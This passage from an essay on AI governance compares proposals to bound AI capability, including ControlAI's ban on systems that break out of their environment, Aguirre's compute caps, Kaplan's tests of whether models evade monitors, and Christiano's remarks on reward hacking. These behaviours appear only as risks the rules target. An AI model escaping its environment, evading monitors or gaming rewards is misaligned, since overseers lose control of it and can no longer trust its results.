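*A Narrow Path* (2024), from ControlAI, the non-profit that Leahy later joined, proposes preventing superintelligence for 20 years. It would prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems, that can break out of their environment, or whose abilities nobody can bound in advance. It would also keep general-purpose systems below superhuman level. A CoEm that worked as Conjecture intended would comply with these rules, but a successful imitative amplifier might not, because its supporters want the finished system to exceed any one person.

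Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues mainly against systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and favors AI that people use as a tool. It proposes capping computation at $10^{27}$ operations for training a system and $10^{20}$ operations per second for running it. The training cap counts both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so a company couldn't avoid it by shifting computation between them. The cap on running a system at least addresses speed and the number of copies, which a limit on perplexity does not.

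Aguirre's compute limits are easier to check than whether a system is "bounded", but they go out of date. Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than $10^{26}$ operations, which is a tenth of Aguirre's training limit. The limit on running a model is also loose. A model that needs a trillion operations per word could still write 100 million words a second.

Kaplan would replace a single cap on loss with three measurements: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether the model can evade monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check all three. The capability score would include gains from training on results as well as from imitation. Designs with readable steps might even do better on the evasion tests, if those steps made evasion harder.

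One of Conjecture's readers suggested a rule simple enough for a legislator: an AI may not do anything you couldn't pay an employee to do. This would work as a human-level bound on each step or each model, but it would barely limit the whole system, because you can also pay 10,000 employees. Applying the rule also requires knowing what people can do, which can change. Another reader pointed out that people were bad at arithmetic until they invented a good way of writing numbers.

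In 2023, Christiano considered whether to prohibit reinforcement learning or large models. He thought a ban on reinforcement learning would be hard to enforce and would still allow reward hacking, since a developer can search for actions that a model predicts will score well. A limit on model size would be easier to check. He preferred small models with process-based training, which is almost the opposite of capping prediction and leaving outcome-based training unrestricted.

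He also argued that technical work on bounded AI matters even if the real solution is a rule, mainly because it reduces what people give up by obeying the rule. A commenter who wanted to prohibit advanced reinforcement learning thought that a country growing rich on imitation-based AI would have little reason to risk something worse. The commenter also thought that the United States, the European Union and China could put pressure on other countries. Another commenter replied that a single country that broke the ban might become the world's leading economy within ten years. The further bounded systems fall behind unrestricted ones, the more a country could gain by breaking the ban.
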